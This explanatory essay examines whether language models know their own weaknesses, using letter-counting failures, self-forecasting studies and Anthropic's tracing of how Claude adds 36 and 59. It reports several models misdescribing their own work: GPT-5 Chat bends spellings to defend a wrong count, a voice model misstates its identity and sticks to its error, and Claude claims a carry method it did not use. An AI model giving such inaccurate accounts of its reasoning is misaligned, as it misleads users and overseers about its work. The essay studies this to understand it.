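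Similar errors appeared with other words. Keegan quotes a Bluesky user who asked which US states have an R in their names and received a list that included Indiana, Illinois and Texas. Those errors, like the third b in "blueberry", add a letter that isn't there. The models that Fu and colleagues tested a year earlier rarely added letters, and when they miscounted a repeated letter, they usually counted too few.

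### Woolf's test

Many people who discussed Healy's post blamed tokens and said language models fundamentally can't count letters. Max Woolf, a data scientist, reasoned that if they were right, every language model should fail on "blueberry". He tested ten within about a week of the launch: GPT-5 Chat, Mini and Nano; OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b; Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash; and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

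Woolf sent each model only the question, with the default settings, as an ordinary user would. Another language model extracted the number from each reply, and Woolf corrected the roughly 0.5 per cent of replies in which he found that it had misread a right answer. He asked about the r's in "strawberry" 100 times and the b's in "blueberry" 274 times.

On "strawberry", every model was right every time except Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sometimes answered two and sometimes four. Most models were also perfect on "blueberry", but GPT-5 Chat was often wrong.

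Many of GPT-5 Chat's correct answers also began with a wrong count. In one reply, it first gave the number of b's as three and began listing their positions, but found partway through that one position had no b. It then wrote the word out letter by letter with a running count and ended with two. It could evidently count the b's this way, but it had given its first number without doing so.

In the replies that stayed wrong, GPT-5 kept the wrong number and changed the list to match it. One reply reduced the word to "b, b, b". Another listed "blueberry" three times and misspelled the last one as "blueberrby", which has a third b. A third reply referred to "one more b before the final part". Some of these replies ended with a green tick.

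GPT-5 Chat answers without a hidden stage of reasoning, so a breakdown that it writes after the number can't be how it arrived at the number, although readers will naturally take it that way. Once the model has written "three", it has to continue from text that includes that answer, and it could continue with either a list with three entries or a correction. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote out the nine letters first, marked each one as a b or not, and gave the total last, so its answer could depend on its list.

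Even the self-corrections don't require introspection, since GPT-5 Chat had both its own sentence and the spelled-out word in front of it.

The models that reason before answering also made mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's summary of its reasoning put one b at the start and two in the middle, much as GPT-5 had told Healy. In its trace, gpt-oss-20b guessed that the answer was probably one, considered adding an explanation, and decided to "just answer" without spelling out the word, though it had room to do so. Another user reported that when the same model did spell out the text, it counted letters correctly in long words and in a string he had typed by mashing the keyboard.

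Woolf called his test informal. It compares only two words, so it can't show how often GPT-5 Chat miscounts in general. But several hundred repetitions are much better evidence than a screenshot, and they establish that the error in Healy's conversation occurs regularly.

### Tokens, or the wrong model

Woolf thought tokenization was a poor explanation for this error. It might have been enough if Healy had asked only once, but Healy wrote the word in several forms, including one with the letters separated, which the tokenizer turns into single-letter tokens. GPT-5 still counted three b's.

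Some people pointed out that the spaced-out word also consists of tokens, but each of those tokens holds only one letter, so tokenization no longer obscures the spelling. A better objection is that GPT-5 may have been repeating "three" rather than counting again, since its earlier answers were already in the conversation when Healy separated the letters. Testing this would require giving GPT-5 Chat the spaced-out word in many fresh conversations. Woolf's trials were fresh conversations, but they all used the ordinary spelling.

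GPT-5's answer of three is also hard to explain by tokenization. In the version of the token explanation that predicts two r's in "strawberry", the model counts one r for each token that contains any. This method can undercount but never overcount, and it gives the correct two b's if the tokenizer splits "blueberry" into "blue" and "berry". Tokens could still be responsible less directly, by leaving the model with a poor grasp of spelling and therefore prone to guess, but that would explain only why GPT-5 was unsure of the number, not why it said three.

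A second possible explanation is that Healy was talking to the wrong model. In ChatGPT, "GPT-5" was a system of several models, and a router decided whether a question went to a quick model or to a slower one that reasons before it answers. Healy's conversation took place on 7 August. The next day, Altman announced that the router, which he called the "autoswitcher", had been out of action for part of the previous day and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison 2025).

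The fault may explain why Healy got the quick model, but not why that model miscounts. Woolf bypassed the router by calling GPT-5 Chat by name through an API, first from a reseller and then directly from OpenAI, and got the error both times. GPT-5 Chat is the version that answers in ChatGPT when the router does not choose reasoning. Users who selected the reasoning version themselves reported that it counted correctly.

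Even a working router might have sent "How many b's are in blueberry?" to the quick model if it judged difficulty by appearance, because the question is short and looks easy. To choose the slower model, the router would have had to predict that the quick one would fail. Whether language models can predict their own failures is a separate question from whether they can count.

### What fame does to a test question

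GPT-5 Chat receives both "strawberry" and "blueberry" as tokens, so tokens alone don't explain why it never miscounted the r's in "strawberry" but often miscounted the b's in "blueberry". Woolf suspected that AI companies had added the strawberry question to their training data because they knew people would ask it. They may not have needed to, because by 2025 the web contained a year's worth of jokes and articles stating that "strawberry" has three r's, and training data drawn from recent web text would have included them.

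Either way, the question no longer tests whether a model can count letters. People asked about "strawberry" because they assumed that a model that could count the r's in that word could count other letters in other words. A model that has memorized "three" can answer correctly without being able to count letters.

Small changes to a word's spelling can show whether a model is counting letters or recalling an answer. If someone adds an r to make "strawberrry", a model that counts will give four, while one that recalls the famous answer will give three. A made-up word is a stricter test, because the model has no answer to recall and no familiar spelling to use.

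*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* documents attempts of this kind from 16 November 2025 with ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini. Gemini failed when the question misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r and added a distracting parenthesis. The other examples include errors on misspelled words and on the r's in an invented word. The paper says such examples were "not hard to find", but they were selected from a handful of attempts aimed at producing errors, so they show that the failures occurred but don't establish a rate. When a model miscounts the letters in a misspelled word, it may have recalled the famous answer, or it may have silently corrected the spelling, as it constantly has to do with real typos, and counted the letters of the corrected word.

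The same paper presents exchanges from 7 January 2026 as evidence that developers had explicitly trained recent models on the strawberry question. Conversations can make memorization plausible, but they can't show whether developers trained the model on the question deliberately or it picked up the answer from web text. Determining that would require the training data, which the companies don't publish.

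An experiment in the paper shows that the "strawberry" question proves little even when nobody has trained a model on it. The researchers trained two small models from scratch on the same text, one with ordinary embeddings and one whose embeddings also included each token's spelling. Asked how many r's are in "strawberry", the ordinary model answered 2 and the other answered 3. But on a set of 2,450 counting questions, the model with spelling information was correct only 27.4 per cent of the time, compared with 12.6 per cent for the ordinary one. The spelling information helped, but testing only "strawberry" would have suggested that it had solved the problem.

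Training on "strawberry" might have contributed to the mistake with "blueberry". The questions are nearly identical, so a model that has learned to answer "three" to one could give the same answer to the other. This is speculation, and a later error with "cranberry" is evidence against a general habit of answering "three" for every berry, because "cranberry" has three r's and that answer would have been correct.

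### Letter counting in 2026

The leading chatbots now usually answer the strawberry question correctly, but as of September 2026 they could still miscount letters in other common words. The evidence for 2026 is mainly screenshots, videos and journalists' trials, which can show that an error still occurs but not how often. The controlled studies described so far tested older or smaller models.

On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X announced that ChatGPT could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". Woolf had already found, eight months earlier, that three versions of GPT-5 answered that question correctly every time. But Gülen reported the old error from GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so the right answer had evidently not held across versions, wordings or both.

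Journalists checked the announcement the same day. 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* confirmed the correct answer but found that ChatGPT repeatedly gave "cranberry" one r. When TechRadar tried GPT-5.5, it answered two. Both articles raised the suspicion that OpenAI had hard-coded the strawberry answer without improving the general skill. The cranberry errors fit that suspicion, but they fit extra training on the one question equally well, so they can't show what OpenAI did. Single trials also vary a great deal. The announcement claimed a second fix, for a riddle about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, and 9to5Google found that it worked while TechRadar found that it didn't.

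Google had similar trouble a few weeks later. Its AI Overview, the generated answer at the top of search results, told users that "Google" contains two p's. The Greek outlet LiFO's *Γιατί η AI της Google δεν μπορεί να γράψει σωστά* relayed this from TechCrunch, along with a case in which the system spelled "journalism" as "j-o-u-r-n-a-d-i-s-m". When a model spells a word out before counting its letters, a mistake like this will carry over into the count. Google acknowledged that AI models still struggle to count letters and said it was working on solutions.

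On 3 June, Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, described ChatGPT failing to count the n's in the days of the week. He doubted that tokens explain such failures because "strawberry" is a common word, so a model should be familiar with its tokens however the tokenizer splits it. His argument, like Fu and colleagues' results, counts against the idea that models fail on rare tokens, but not against the idea that tokens hide letters.

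*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, September 2026) describes a viral video that closely resembles Healy's conversation. A content creator called Husk asked ChatGPT's Voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen". It answered three, one too few, then spelled the word aloud correctly and concluded that "those are three e's". It repeated its answer when Husk pointed out the fourth e, and again when he noted that it had now spelled out four e's about five times. Like GPT-5 Chat, it gave a count before spelling the word and did not correct the count afterward.

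In the video, ChatGPT also made a false statement about itself, telling Husk that its underlying model was GPT-6. According to Landymore, an OpenAI employee replied that Voice was running an older model called GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a more powerful model but had not done so here. Husk asked why it wouldn't do so when a user was telling it to check its answer, and the employee agreed that this was a good point.

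## Anthropic's instruction to number the letters: knowing when to expect an error

A model usually counts the letters in a word correctly if it writes them out first, but something has to make it do so. In 2024 and 2025, Claude's developer, Anthropic, included an instruction to do this in Claude's system prompt. Later prompts omit the instruction, which raises the question of whether newer versions of Claude had learned when to count step by step without being told.

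### The instruction and its removal

Anthropic's public *system prompts* page lists the prompts that Claude's website and mobile apps place before each conversation. The February 2025 prompt for Claude Sonnet 3.7 requires Claude to think step by step when asked to count words, letters or characters, and to answer only after counting them "by assigning a number to each".

The prompt for the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 has an earlier form of the rule. Anthropic told Claude that its counts of words or letters would be reliable only if it put a numbered tag after every item. For a long text, Claude had to tell the user that it could only approximate the count unless it copied out and tagged every item.

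With this method, the model counts the r's in "strawberry" by writing s, t, r (1), a, w, b, e, r (2), r (3), y. It needs only the next letter and the previous tag to write each new tag, and the last tag is the answer. It also matters that the answer comes last, because when GPT-5 Chat miscounted the b's in "blueberry", it gave the number first and sometimes altered the spelling to match.

The October version also describes a weakness. If a user had asked Claude 3.5 whether it was good at counting letters, it could have repeated Anthropic's sentence, which would not have been evidence that Claude had noticed anything about itself. The February version only tells Claude what to do. In the same prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that its knowledge about itself is limited to what the prompt contains and what is publicly available. Anthropic also tells Claude not to mention its instructions unless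 they are pertinent, so a user who watched Claude number the letters of a word could easily have credited the model with a caution that came from Anthropic.

The first prompt for Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, has no such rule. Neither do the prompts for Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the last from October 2025.

### Why Anthropic may have removed it

Anthropic's page doesn't explain the change. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) suggested that the new models might no longer need the instruction. He asked Claude Sonnet 4 how many r's are in "strawberry", once on the website and once through the API, and it answered correctly both times. The API trial is more informative because Anthropic's published prompts don't apply there. Woolf's test also supports the suggestion. Woolf sent Sonnet 4 only the question, and it still marked the letters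 of "blueberry" one by one before giving a total, which is close to the procedure in the old instruction.

But the explanation fails for a second rule that Anthropic dropped. The 3.7 prompt told Claude to quote every premise of a classic puzzle word for word, to check that it wasn't a new variant. Willison gave Sonnet 4 a riddle by Riley Goodside, which alters the old one about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy because the boy is her son. In Goodside's version, the surgeon is explicitly male and the boy's father, so there is nothing to solve. Sonnet 4 answered that the boy must have two fathers. When Willison put the old rule back into the prompt, the model still needed a lot of prodding.

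So Anthropic removed at least one instruction while the weakness it addressed remained, which makes the removal of the counting rule weak evidence that Claude no longer needed it. The riddle also suggests that Anthropic may have dropped some rules because they did little good.

*comparing system prompts across claude versions* (2025), a blog post by Drew Breunig, gives a more detailed theory. Breunig calls lines like the counting rule hot-fixes. A developer patches a problem with a sentence in the prompt, then trains the next model not to need it. He thinks Anthropic almost certainly used reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to teach Claude 4 to count step by step. His evidence is that all the hot-fixes he had found in the 3.7 prompt are gone from the Claude 4 prompt and that Claude 4 answered the strawberry question correctly.

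Breunig's example of a new patch is a rule against opening replies with flattery. Anthropic added it to the Claude 4 prompt about a month after OpenAI had trouble with an overly flattering GPT-4o, which he thinks was too late for new training. The prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 omit the rule, which fits his theory. The puzzle rule fits it badly, because that rule disappeared before training had fixed the problem with the surgeon riddle.

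Another change to the prompt may have made the counting rule less necessary. In Sonnet 3.7's prompt, Anthropic told Claude to give "the shortest answer it can", which for a counting question is a bare number, and the counting rule made an exception to this. In the Claude 4 prompts, Anthropic instead asks for concise answers to very simple questions and thorough answers to complex ones.

A proper test of Willison's suggestion would run Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 through the API on many words, with and without the rule. If he is right, the rule should help Sonnet 3.7 and make no difference to Sonnet 4. Even that result would show only that Sonnet 4 has a good habit, not that it expects to make a mistake.

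### Having a method and choosing it

In the comments on Long's LessWrong post, one commenter argued that older models can spell a word out and count its letters when told to, but don't do so unprompted because they don't expect the task to be difficult. Long objected that such a model would still rely on a memorized spelling. The commenter agreed but thought this missed the point, which was that the model has the knowledge but doesn't know how to access it or that it should try.

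In the GPT-3.5 Turbo transcript from the same discussion, the model reached three r's once the user told it to keep a tally, which supports the claim about ability. Xu and Ma's experiments are much better evidence, because GPT-4o became almost perfect when they had it work through the count. The prompts gave the model a method but no information about the words, so it must already have known the spellings.

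The claim about expectations is harder to establish. A model may skip the method because it doesn't expect an error, or because its training or system prompt favours short answers. In Woolf's test, gpt-oss-20b guessed that "blueberry" probably has one b and didn't go on to spell the word. "Probably" may have reflected real uncertainty or been a turn of phrase.

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) calls these two steps monitoring and control. The paper surveys research on whether models can assess and regulate their own processing. Monitoring means making a judgement, such as that an answer is likely to be wrong, and control means acting on it, for instance by changing strategy. A model that miscounts may have failed at either step.

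The survey also borrows a distinction from psychology between knowing how to apply a strategy and knowing when and why to apply it. Psychologists call the second kind conditional knowledge. Anthropic's instruction gave the model a crude form of it. The rule covered every request to count letters, even in "cat", but no other task that depends on spelling, such as writing a word backwards. A model that could predict its own errors could skip the procedure for "cat" and use it when reversing a word, without a separate rule for each.

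### Karpathy's proposal

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar diagnosis in July 2024. In *Jagged Intelligence*, he used the title phrase for the way language models can solve complex mathematical problems and still fail at very simple tasks. One of his examples is ChatGPT finding two r's in "barrier", which has three. He writes that people's abilities tend to improve together as they grow up, whereas it often isn't obvious which tasks a model will fail.

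Karpathy doesn't consider these failures fundamental. He thinks models mainly lack "cognitive self-knowledge", and that developers will need more sophisticated post-training (the stage that includes fine-tuning) to provide it. In his view, this stage had mostly consisted of getting models to imitate human labellers and making everything bigger.

Letter counting shows why imitation is a poor way to teach a model when to expect an error. A person asked how many r's are in "barrier" looks at the word and writes "3". A model that learns to copy this learns to give a number immediately, though it can't look at the letters. Training would have to take the model's own mistakes into account instead. A developer could have the model count letters in thousands of words, check the answers with a short program, and reward it for spelling the word out first, or for expressing doubt, on the kinds of words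 it tends to get wrong.

If Breunig is right, Anthropic did something like this with Claude 4. But such training could produce only a habit of spelling words out. The self-knowledge Karpathy describes also requires the model's caution to increase with its actual error rate.

### How well models forecast their own success

Researchers can measure this by asking a model how likely it is to answer a question correctly and comparing the forecast with the result. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, did so with ten open models of up to about 14 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic that the models had to answer without written steps. Each model first estimated its accuracy on a question as a number, which Yax and colleagues compared with the probability the model assigned to the correct option. The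 average correlation was 0.04, so the forecasts were practically useless.

Larger models do somewhat better. According to Liu and colleagues, a study by Barkan and colleagues found that leading models predict their own success better than chance. But reasoning models were no better at this than others, and the predictions didn't improve as models became more familiar with a task.

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on such forecasts. They first made six models answer every one of a set of hard questions from several fields. They then let the models decline questions, and in a further version told them to consider how much effort a question would take before deciding whether to answer.

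| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer everything | Accuracy on answered questions when it could decline | The same, after considering effort | Quality of its choices to decline, without and with considering effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 0.39, 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2% | 32.2% | 39.4% | 0.32, 0.59 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 44.4% | 46.9% | 0.42, 0.55 |
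| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4% | 52.5% | 53.0% | 0.04, 0.07 |
| Qwen 3 30B (reasoning) | 27.7% | 29.0% | 29.4% | 0.16, 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 27.4% | 27.0% | 0.13, 0.06 |

The last column combines the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong with the share of its potential errors that it avoided by declining, and a perfect score is 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained most from considering effort, but it was still wrong on about 60 per cent of the questions it chose to answer. Gemini hardly changed its behaviour, even though its ratings before answering became more informative when it considered effort and similar questions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that Gemini and the open models made useful estimates but failed to use them to decide when to decline. In Liu and colleagues' terms, these models had some success at monitoring but little at control.

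In the main part of the study, 12 models gave ratings after answering, across 38 tasks. Their confidence was nearly always too high, and the effort they reported was usually a better guide to whether they had failed. The effort ratings could still reflect what a model has learned about which kinds of question are generally hard, rather than knowledge of itself. Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave this open, but they find that larger models report less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, which suggests that the ratings depend partly on the model.

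### What training improves

Training can make forecasts much better. Yax and colleagues added a small set of adjustable values and a probe to each of their models and trained these to predict the model's accuracy. On topics they had kept out of the training data, the average correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.73. Part of the improvement may come from the change of method, since the untrained models stated a number while the trained forecast was read from the models' internal values. The additions also left the models unable to answer questions, so the experiment didn't produce a model that could express well-founded doubt in conversation.

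Yax and colleagues then examined what the forecasts were tracking. One candidate was consistency, which measures how strongly the model favours a single option. For a question with M options, it is

consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. If all options are equally likely, consistency is 0, and if the model always picks the same one, it is 1. Suppose that a model gives one of four options a probability of 97 per cent and each of the others 1 per cent. Its consistency is about 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is correct. If it is wrong, the model's accuracy is only 0.01.

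On the science and medical questions, the trained forecasts correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. For Qwen 3.5 9B on medical questions, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.81. The forecasts were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the test topics were much closer to the training topics, the same model's forecasts correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to other subjects, but they learned to track accuracy later and only on questions similar to the training data.

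A forecast based on the consistency of a model's answers would catch only some letter-counting errors. GPT-5 Chat sometimes found two b's in "blueberry" and sometimes three, so such a forecast would have given some warning. But if a model always answers "two" when asked how many r's are in "strawberry", the forecast would rate that wrong answer as safe. Training on letter counting might teach a model to expect that error too, though Yax and colleagues' results suggest that what it learned would not extend far beyond the kind of question it practised on.

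Neither experiment included letter counting. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used a related task, unscrambling words, but it was in the easier set, and they let models decline questions only in the hard set. How well current models can forecast their own letter counts is therefore still an open question, though it would be easy to test. A researcher would ask the model for a forecast and a count in separate conversations, for several thousand words, and forbid written steps so that the model couldn't correct its count. Given Fu and colleagues' results, a model that forecasts well should be less confident about words with more repeated letters.

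In Woolf's results, GPT-5 Chat never miscounted the r's in "strawberry" but often miscounted the b's in "blueberry". A model that relied on what people had written about chatbots would predict more errors on "strawberry", since that was the famous failure. If GPT-5 Chat rated itself less likely to be right on "blueberry", that would be some evidence that it tracked its own performance.

### Doubt in a written-out count

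Models sometimes express doubt while they work, which can look like knowledge of their own weakness. In the conversation on the OpenAI forum, for example, GPT-4o spelled "strawberry" correctly and counted three r's, but at first rejected that count because it had expected two.

It was reasonable for GPT-4o to check the tally, since a model can make mistakes in one. But it resolved the conflict the wrong way. GPT-4o is more accurate when it works through a count than when it answers directly, so a model that knew this about itself would have trusted the tally and rejected the answer of two. The doubt also doesn't require introspection, since any reader who expected two could have noticed the conflict.

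Conversely, the example doesn't prove that GPT-4o had no information about its own reliability. It is a single conversation, and the model may have been keeping its answer consistent with an earlier one. It does show that a model can spell a word and tally its letters correctly but still give the wrong count, because it also has to answer with the tally instead of its first guess.

Reasoning models recheck themselves often, so a single expression of doubt means even less coming from them. They may have learned to write "wait" or count again on almost any question because doing so sometimes catches an error and earns a reward in training. More checking doesn't necessarily improve self-assessment. Liu and colleagues cite work by Sha and colleagues in which long reasoning made models more accurate but worse at judging whether they were right, and a study by Lu and colleagues in which faulty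 reflection reinforced reasoning models' errors.

Researchers could test whether the doubts are informative by collecting many written-out counts and comparing how often doubt appears in those with and without a slip in the tally. If doubt is equally common in both, it is a habit. If it is more common after slips, the model is detecting something, but it could be finding the slip by reading its own text, as a person might, so the result alone wouldn't establish introspection.

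## Adding 36 and 59: Claude describes a method it did not use

Outside researchers can't look inside GPT-5 to see how it arrived at three b's in "blueberry", but Anthropic's researchers can look inside Claude. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024, to add 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95. When they asked how, it described the method that schools teach, but they had found that the network used a different one.

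### How the tracing works

Much of a language model's computation happens in units called neurons. They are hard to interpret individually because one neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. Anthropic's team therefore trained a second network to imitate the parts of Claude that contain the neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail. This second network has 30 million units, called features. Only a few are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6.

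For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The imitation is imperfect, so they add terms to correct its errors, though they can't interpret these terms. They then remove the connections that had little influence and group similar features by hand to produce a diagram of the steps from question to answer.

The diagram describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in Claude itself and check whether the later steps and the answer change as the diagram predicts.

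Addition suits this method because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and record which ones activated each feature. They could then label a feature by what it responded to, such as a total of about 92.

### From 36 and 59 to 95

One pathway estimates the size of the sum. Features for the rough size of the two numbers activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates a feature for a sum near 92. Another computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates a feature for a sum ending in 5.

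Together, the two results determine the answer, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Either result alone would leave other possibilities, such as 91 or 94 for a sum near 92, and 15 or 85 for a sum ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate can be off by a few without causing an error. The fuller diagram by Ameisen and colleagues also has a path of intermediate precision, which helps narrow down the size of the sum.

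The feature for "6 and 9" works like an entry in a memorized addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such entries. A feature adds up a contribution from each input and becomes active if the total is above zero. If f(a, b) is that total for the sum a + b, then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4),

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature that was active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would make the left side positive, so it would also have to be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. The model therefore can't get from the separate numbers to a general "sum is 5" feature in one step. It needs features for particular combinations in between.

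When the researchers suppressed the feature for the 6 in 36, Claude answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because suppressing the 9 gave 91. More importantly, the features for the size of the sum stayed mostly intact in both tests, and suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit pathway. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the ones column through the carry, so the two columns could not be separated this cleanly.

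The feature for "6 and 9" was also active in text that contained no visible sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped Claude predict the year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature therefore seems to be a general part of how Claude adds.

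### What Claude said it did

Lindsey and colleagues asked for the sum in one word and then asked, "Briefly, how did you get that?" Claude replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The researchers also traced how Claude produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features, so the different wording had not made Claude switch to the school method.

| Part of the sum | Claude's account | What the tracing found |
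| --- | --- | --- |
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15 | A memorized entry: 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5 |
| Carry | Carry the 1 | No corresponding step |
| Tens digit | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | An estimate that the whole sum is near 92 |

Claude's account of its method is a confabulation, although Claude did combine the 6 and the 9 as it said. The tens digit came from the estimate, which adds roughly 36 and 60 and so reaches the nineties without adding 3 and 5 or carrying a 1.

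Claude got the sum right, so there is no error that tokens could explain. It evidently had the information that 36 ends in 6, much as a model can have information about the letters inside "berry". A model can therefore do something correctly and still misdescribe how it did it.

The mismatch probably comes from training, which rewards a model for predicting "95" after "36+59=", whatever internal method produces the number. Training also rewards the model for predicting how people explain sums, and people usually describe carrying. Neither reward depends on whether the explanation matches the method. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this may be why Claude "seems to be unaware" of its own strategy.

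*Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, a post on LessWrong, makes the same point more generally. Models first learn by predicting text that others wrote, so they need to understand people more than they need to understand themselves. A commenter added that this text includes many people describing their own thoughts, but called learning to predict such descriptions "training in acting".

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because Lindsey and colleagues report tracing the 95 but not the sentence that explained it. One test would be to ask Claude about an answer it reached by a method people don't normally use, such as working out the year of a citation by adding the volume number to the journal's founding date. If Claude said it chose 1995 because it remembered the date, that would be further evidence that it copies the explanations people give.

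### Whether Claude was explaining how to add

A teacher who asks "How did you get that?" usually wants steps that justify the answer, so a person who saw at a glance that the sum was 95 might reasonably reply with the school method. On this reading, Claude correctly showed that 36 and 59 make 95 and did not make a false claim about how it got the answer.

The wording is some evidence against this. Claude was asked what it had done, and it answered "I added". But worked solutions often use the same phrase, so Claude may have picked it up as a convention. Lindsey and colleagues report only one wording of the question and one reply, which isn't enough to decide. A better test would ask Claude for a method it would teach and, separately, whether it had used that method to get 95. If Claude still claimed to have carried the one, the claim would be false. If it said it couldn't tell, the original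 reply would look more like a demonstration.

If the objection is right, the reply wasn't about Claude, so it shows neither that Claude is wrong about itself nor that Claude has self-knowledge.

People also misdescribe their own thinking. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who found that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations for their decisions.

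### What the tracing may have missed

Lindsey and colleagues write that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes. The method also takes Claude's attention patterns as given. These patterns determine which earlier tokens the model draws information from. The diagram can therefore show that information about the 6 reached the answer, but not why the model moved it there. Anthropic acknowledges that the tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

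The evidence that Claude used the two pathways is stronger than the evidence that it didn't also carry the one. Suppressing features in the real model changed its answers, but the tracing missed part of the computation, and Claude could have carried the one there.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a more specific reason for doubt. In a toy model whose workings were known, cross-layer transcoders, the type of imitation network Anthropic used, could replace a long chain of steps with several short, separate chains that produced the same behaviour. The school method of addition is a chain of steps and the pathways found in Claude are parallel, so the tool could have made Claude's method look less like the school method than it is. However, Ameisen and colleagues point out that Nikankin and colleagues, who analysed neurons instead, also found parallel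 rules of thumb about size and remainders.

Other models may add differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for the ones, tens and hundreds digits, which seems closer to column-by-column addition. The same explanation could be more accurate for one model than another.

### Steps written before the answer

Later studies have mostly examined steps that a model writes before its answer, rather than explanations that it gives afterwards, like Claude's.

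In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) had three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters multiply two-digit numbers by long multiplication. For 36 × 59, a model would write the partial products 324 and 1,800 and add them to get 2,124. The researchers changed one partial product slightly, for example from 324 to 327, and let the model finish. A model that adds the written numbers will then give 2,127. They used the results to train a probe that detects from the model's internal state whether the answer comes from the written steps.

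| Model | Steps add up and produce the answer | Steps add up but don't produce the answer | Steps produce the answer but their sum is misstated | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.4% | 23.6% | 7.9% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54.4% | 15.8% | 6.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2% | 7.9% | 26.2% | 53.7% |

The second column of figures is the closest parallel to Claude's account, because the written method is coherent but the answer did not come from it. Hong and colleagues attribute these answers to direct recall, but their test can't distinguish recall from a hidden calculation like Claude's, since neither would use the written products.

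They then trained the models with rewards for correct answers and for written steps that matched the detected route. In multiplication, the models mostly kept writing the same kind of steps but began to use them, which made their descriptions more accurate. In the cases that became more faithful, changing a partial product altered the output 72 per cent of the time, up from 29 per cent before training. On factual questions and questions with misleading hints, the models instead changed what they reported, and this improvement hardly carried over to multiplication. A model that learns to report honestly on one kind of task may therefore still misdescribe its arithmetic.

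In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for the carry in Olmo 3 7B, an open model, as it added numbers of up to six digits. Dalton could read the carries from the model's internal values using probes. But when Dalton altered those values to add or remove a carry, the answer rarely changed as it would under the school method. The most successful technique produced the expected answer for 12.5 per cent of 64 test pairs, and another never did. As with the letter counts that Datta and colleagues found, a probe can read information that the model may not be using.

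A signal that looks like a carry may also be something else. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, found an apparent carry signal that was probably the tens digit of the answer, because the two always changed together in the test examples.

Carries mattered more when the model had written them out. Dalton stopped Olmo from attending to passages in its own working and measured how much its later predictions changed. In the fully trained version, blocking statements about carries changed the predictions more than blocking comparable random passages did. "I carried the 1" can therefore describe a step a model uses if it writes the step before answering, even if the same sentence would be a confabulation after a one-word reply.

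### Explaining a wrong sum

Suppose that Claude had answered 85. In the computation that Lindsey and colleagues traced, the cause would probably be a size estimate that was too low, while an answer of 98 would point to an error in the last-digit pathway. These are predictions from the diagram, because the researchers traced only a correct answer to this sum. A model that copies human explanations would probably say that it forgot to carry, since that is the likely reason a pupil would write 85. If Claude can't describe how it got the sum right, there is little reason to trust its explanation of a wrong answer, whether it cites a forgotten carry or its tokens.

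*The Shape of Addition* (2026) investigates such errors without asking the model. It assumes that the model usually adds each pair of digits correctly, so a digit one too low indicates a lost carry and a digit one too high indicates an extra carry. This is better evidence than an apology from the model, but a slightly wrong estimate could produce the same wrong digit. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to correct the suspected carry inside the network and see whether the right answer appeared. Dalton mostly failed to achieve that kind of control.

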